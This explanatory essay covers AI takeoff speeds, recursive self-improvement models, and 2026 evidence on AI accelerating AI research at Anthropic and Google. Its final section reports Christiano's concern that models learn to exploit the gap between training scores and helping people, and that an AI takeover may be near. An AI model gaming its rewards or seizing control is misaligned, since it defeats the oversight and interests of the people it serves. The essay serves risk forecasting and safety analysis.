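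Software is also easy to copy. If a developer trains a system on 100,000 chips and each copy needs one chip to run, the developer can start 100,000 copies on the day training ends. The gain is smaller than 100,000 new workers, because those chips would otherwise have been running the previous model. Copying multiplies the difference between the two models, so it produces a jump only if the new model is already much better than the previous one.

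### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano's main argument, from a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, is that somebody will build a slightly worse AI system before anyone builds an extremely capable one. Suppose a system that can do $10 trillion worth of work a year is two years away. A system that can do $3 trillion worth would already be extremely profitable, so companies would compete to build it sooner and put it to use. By the time the stronger system arrives, the economy has changed, rival developers are close behind, and people can use AI to study and contain AI.

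Christiano's argument works only if the weaker system that comes first is useful. Nuclear weapons are the best historical counterexample, because there was no cheap, weak version to sell first. Aircraft fit his argument better, because people used planes for years before any could cross an ocean.

Yudkowsky also doubts that there will be much economic warning. Laws, licences and habit may keep AI out of medicine, construction and other large industries for years, so a very powerful system could appear while economic output is still growing at its usual pace. This is a good objection to measuring takeoff by economic output, but a weaker one to the claim that slightly worse systems come first, since people can build and test a model before hospitals are allowed to use it.

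So far, AI has developed much as Christiano's argument suggests. Developers sell each generation of models soon after they train it, and they spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year looking for the next improvement. With so many people searching, a large and easy gain is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. They could still miss an idea that nobody expects to work, as researchers missed ceramic superconductors until 1986.

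### Why small innovations add up smoothly

Hanson starts from innovation in general. He argues that most economic growth comes from many small improvements, and that even a famous invention usually needs years of minor ones before it becomes profitable. He also notes that a few papers get most of the citations in every field, and that the pattern in computer science looks much like that elsewhere, so he sees no sign that ideas about AI come in unusually large lumps.

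Progress is smoother when it comes from many small advances than from a few large ones. If a field averages a hundred equally important, independent advances a year, the yearly total typically varies by about 10%, and progress practically never doubles in a year. If it averages four, the chance of at least double the usual progress is about 5% each year. If it averages one, the chance is 26%.

Hanson concludes that no single team is likely to outpace everyone else. Yudkowsky replies that the human brain was itself a very large lump, which one species acquired and the others could neither copy nor trade for.

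The record since 2008 supports each of them on a different point. The success of general-purpose language models counts against Hanson's expectation that progress would depend on many specialised components. But ideas, such as those behind reasoning models, have spread between developers as quickly as he would expect. That makes it less likely that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, unless it kept its ideas secret.

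### The olympiad forecasts of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to turn their disagreement into a bet, because they expected many of the same things in the near term. In November 2021 they found one question on which their odds differed, which was whether an AI system would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16%, and Christiano at less than 8%.

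In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model both reached the gold standard. This favours Yudkowsky, and Bayes' rule says by how much:

new odds = old odds × (16% ÷ 8%) = old odds × 2

Someone who began with even odds between the two views should now give Yudkowsky's a 67% chance. If no system had reached gold, they should have given Christiano's view only a 52% chance, because Christiano had put the probability of that outcome at 92% and Yudkowsky at 84%.

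A factor of two is modest, and even that may be too high. Both men thought gold was unlikely, and both gave quick estimates as limits rather than exact figures. The question was also about how soon AI would reach a certain level in one subject, while their dispute is about how abruptly general ability will rise. Google's specialised systems had already come within one point of gold in 2024, so the progress looks more like a steep climb than a sudden jump.

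Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem on one of the papers under contest conditions at less than 4%. Both models that reached gold in 2025 solved five problems and missed the sixth, which very few of the students solved. His forecast would therefore have looked better if the question had been about solving the hardest problem rather than winning gold.

### When AI does AI research

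Yudkowsky's case for extremely fast progress depends heavily on feedback: better AI can do AI research, which produces better AI. This could feel like a discontinuity to people living through it, but AI Impacts notes that it would not strictly be one, because each step would be only a little faster than the last.

Whether the process speeds up depends on a race between two effects. Better AI makes research faster, but research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and let r be the number of times its research ability doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of ability then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI does that research twice as fast:

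time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take:

| r | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 192 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 11 months | 10.5 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |

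Progress accelerates only when r is greater than 1, meaning that each gain leads to more than enough research to produce the next. If r is 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that they total only 41 months, at which point the formula gives infinite ability. Real systems would hit some limit first. If r is 1.07, progress also keeps speeding up, but it takes more than 22 years to reach the same point. A self-sustaining process can therefore be quite slow at first, and no curve in the table contains a jump.

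AI Impacts objects that positive feedback is common in the world but rarely moves fast or far enough to dominate. Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is the first nuclear reactor, where positive feedback did dominate. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. Until the pile was large enough, each generation of neutrons was smaller than the last and the reaction died away. Once each generation was 1.0006 times the size of the last, the reaction doubled about every two minutes.

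Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = (research gain × share that survives) ÷ added difficulty

The research gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Failed tests, human review and waiting for experiments reduce that gain. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 10%, but only 60% of that gain remains, and the next improvement is 5% harder to find. Dividing the remaining 6% gain by the 5% increase in difficulty gives 1.2. Because this ratio is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of models to the next. If only 40% of the gain remained, the ratio would be 0.8 and the effect of small gains would fade.

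Hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress but, in Burtsev's simplest model, leaves this number unchanged. Fast progress is therefore not proof of self-amplification, and a process that has just crossed the threshold may look like an ordinary speed-up. Time matters as well. An improvement helps research only after it has reached a working successor, and however fast the research itself runs, this delay limits the growth of any extra gain to

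fastest growth rate = ln(reproduction number) ÷ delay

With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the extra gain takes at least about 1.9 years to double. The process can also stop on its own if progress within one approach gets harder faster than AI gets better at research.

Companies that learn from each other can cross the threshold together. If each of two developers has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and improvements at one add 0.4 at the other, the combined number is 1.1. This would be closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's, since the whole industry would accelerate and no single project would have to get far ahead of the others.

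### Two requirements for a self-sustaining acceleration

Measuring research ability with a single number means assuming that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that no number of first-year students would add up to one outstanding AI researcher. His model separates improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks.

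A self-sustaining acceleration, with no extra chips or people, requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. With unlimited AI work on the automated tasks, the most that research capacity can grow is

maximum gain = (1 ÷ share only humans can do)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, automating half of the tasks can raise research capacity at most sixfold, while automating 90% can raise it about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

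Tadepalli then asks whether recent progress was fast enough. He measures both kinds of improvement against the growth of research staff at leading developers, which was about 0.86 a year in natural logarithms, or a factor of 2.4. Efficiency grew by about 0.92 a year on the same scale, so

return on efficiency = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The return has to be above 1, and the return for efficiency is barely above it. The return for capability is higher, at 3.45, but estimating it takes more assumptions because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons to better software, and combines the time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's test. On that basis, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

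That rate looks high. At one doubling every 131 days, less than 3% of the human-only work would be left after about seventeen months, counting hardware growth. Real research probably has more very long and poorly defined projects than METR's test. With the lowest value Tadepalli considers for the spread of task lengths, each doubling automates only about 30% of what remains.

To allow for such doubts, he ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in published research:

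| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so the acceleration sustains itself | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the evidence, most of which is weak. He warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations. When he sorted the simulations by the speed of efficiency progress, none in the slowest fifth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, while 85% in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

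The model also leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments, and a shortage could stop the process even if AI labour were plentiful. It also leaves out the possibility that an AI system could judge which ideas to try better than any person, which could speed research up more than the model allows. The result describes where progress eventually leads, so even in a simulation that meets both conditions, progress may not accelerate noticeably in the next few years.

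### Has AI research already sped up?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They compared the recent pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

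| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's older models scored too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less closely fitted to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case 1.4 would be misleading.

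METR staff guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. The staff thought other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the pace may have risen less on messier work.

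Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, which makes the report more credible than a company's own announcement.

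Anthropic's statements were slightly more cautious. In August it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the August document, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between "about two" and "less than two" is tiny, but it matters because Anthropic had used the number to describe how close it was to a danger level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

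Counts of code give a larger number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that with eight times the code, each researcher gets more than twice as much done, if the code is as good and as concise as before. His colleagues disagree about the assumptions. In one simple model, output grows with the cube root of the amount of code when other work stays the same, so eight times the code only doubles output. Doubling researchers' output may also less than double the pace of progress, because they still have to wait for experiments.

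However, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end. AI was taking over some parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and investment.

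A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs by itself, and that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November.

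The October report is better evidence about speed because it assessed the whole process of research and development. Four releases in five weeks show that a company can finish products quickly, but they were versions of one generation, and the phrase "a major factor" gives no measure of speed. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains that came after the report's data ended. Google and Anthropic could also differ, since they organise research differently and METR's headline figure covers only well-specified tasks.

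Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from METR's findings that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One doubling of the pace of research is weak evidence for that. Useful coding agents could raise the pace once and then leave it at the new level, as a faster computer would. To show that the feedback sustains itself, evaluators would need to see the pace rise again with each new generation of models, after accounting for extra chips and staff. Even if the pace did double, the faster rate of progress would add only one extra year's worth over twelve months, far too little to count as a ten-year jump.

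### Gradual progress and near-term danger

Christiano believes progress is gradual, but at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the difference.

The two views are compatible because danger depends on how capable AI becomes and how well people can control it, as well as on how suddenly it improves. Suppose existing safeguards can handle systems up to a capability level of 10, the best system is at 4, and that level doubles every eight months. AI would pass the limit in less than eleven months without any jump. People could foresee this, but they would have to build better safeguards or agree to slow down before then.
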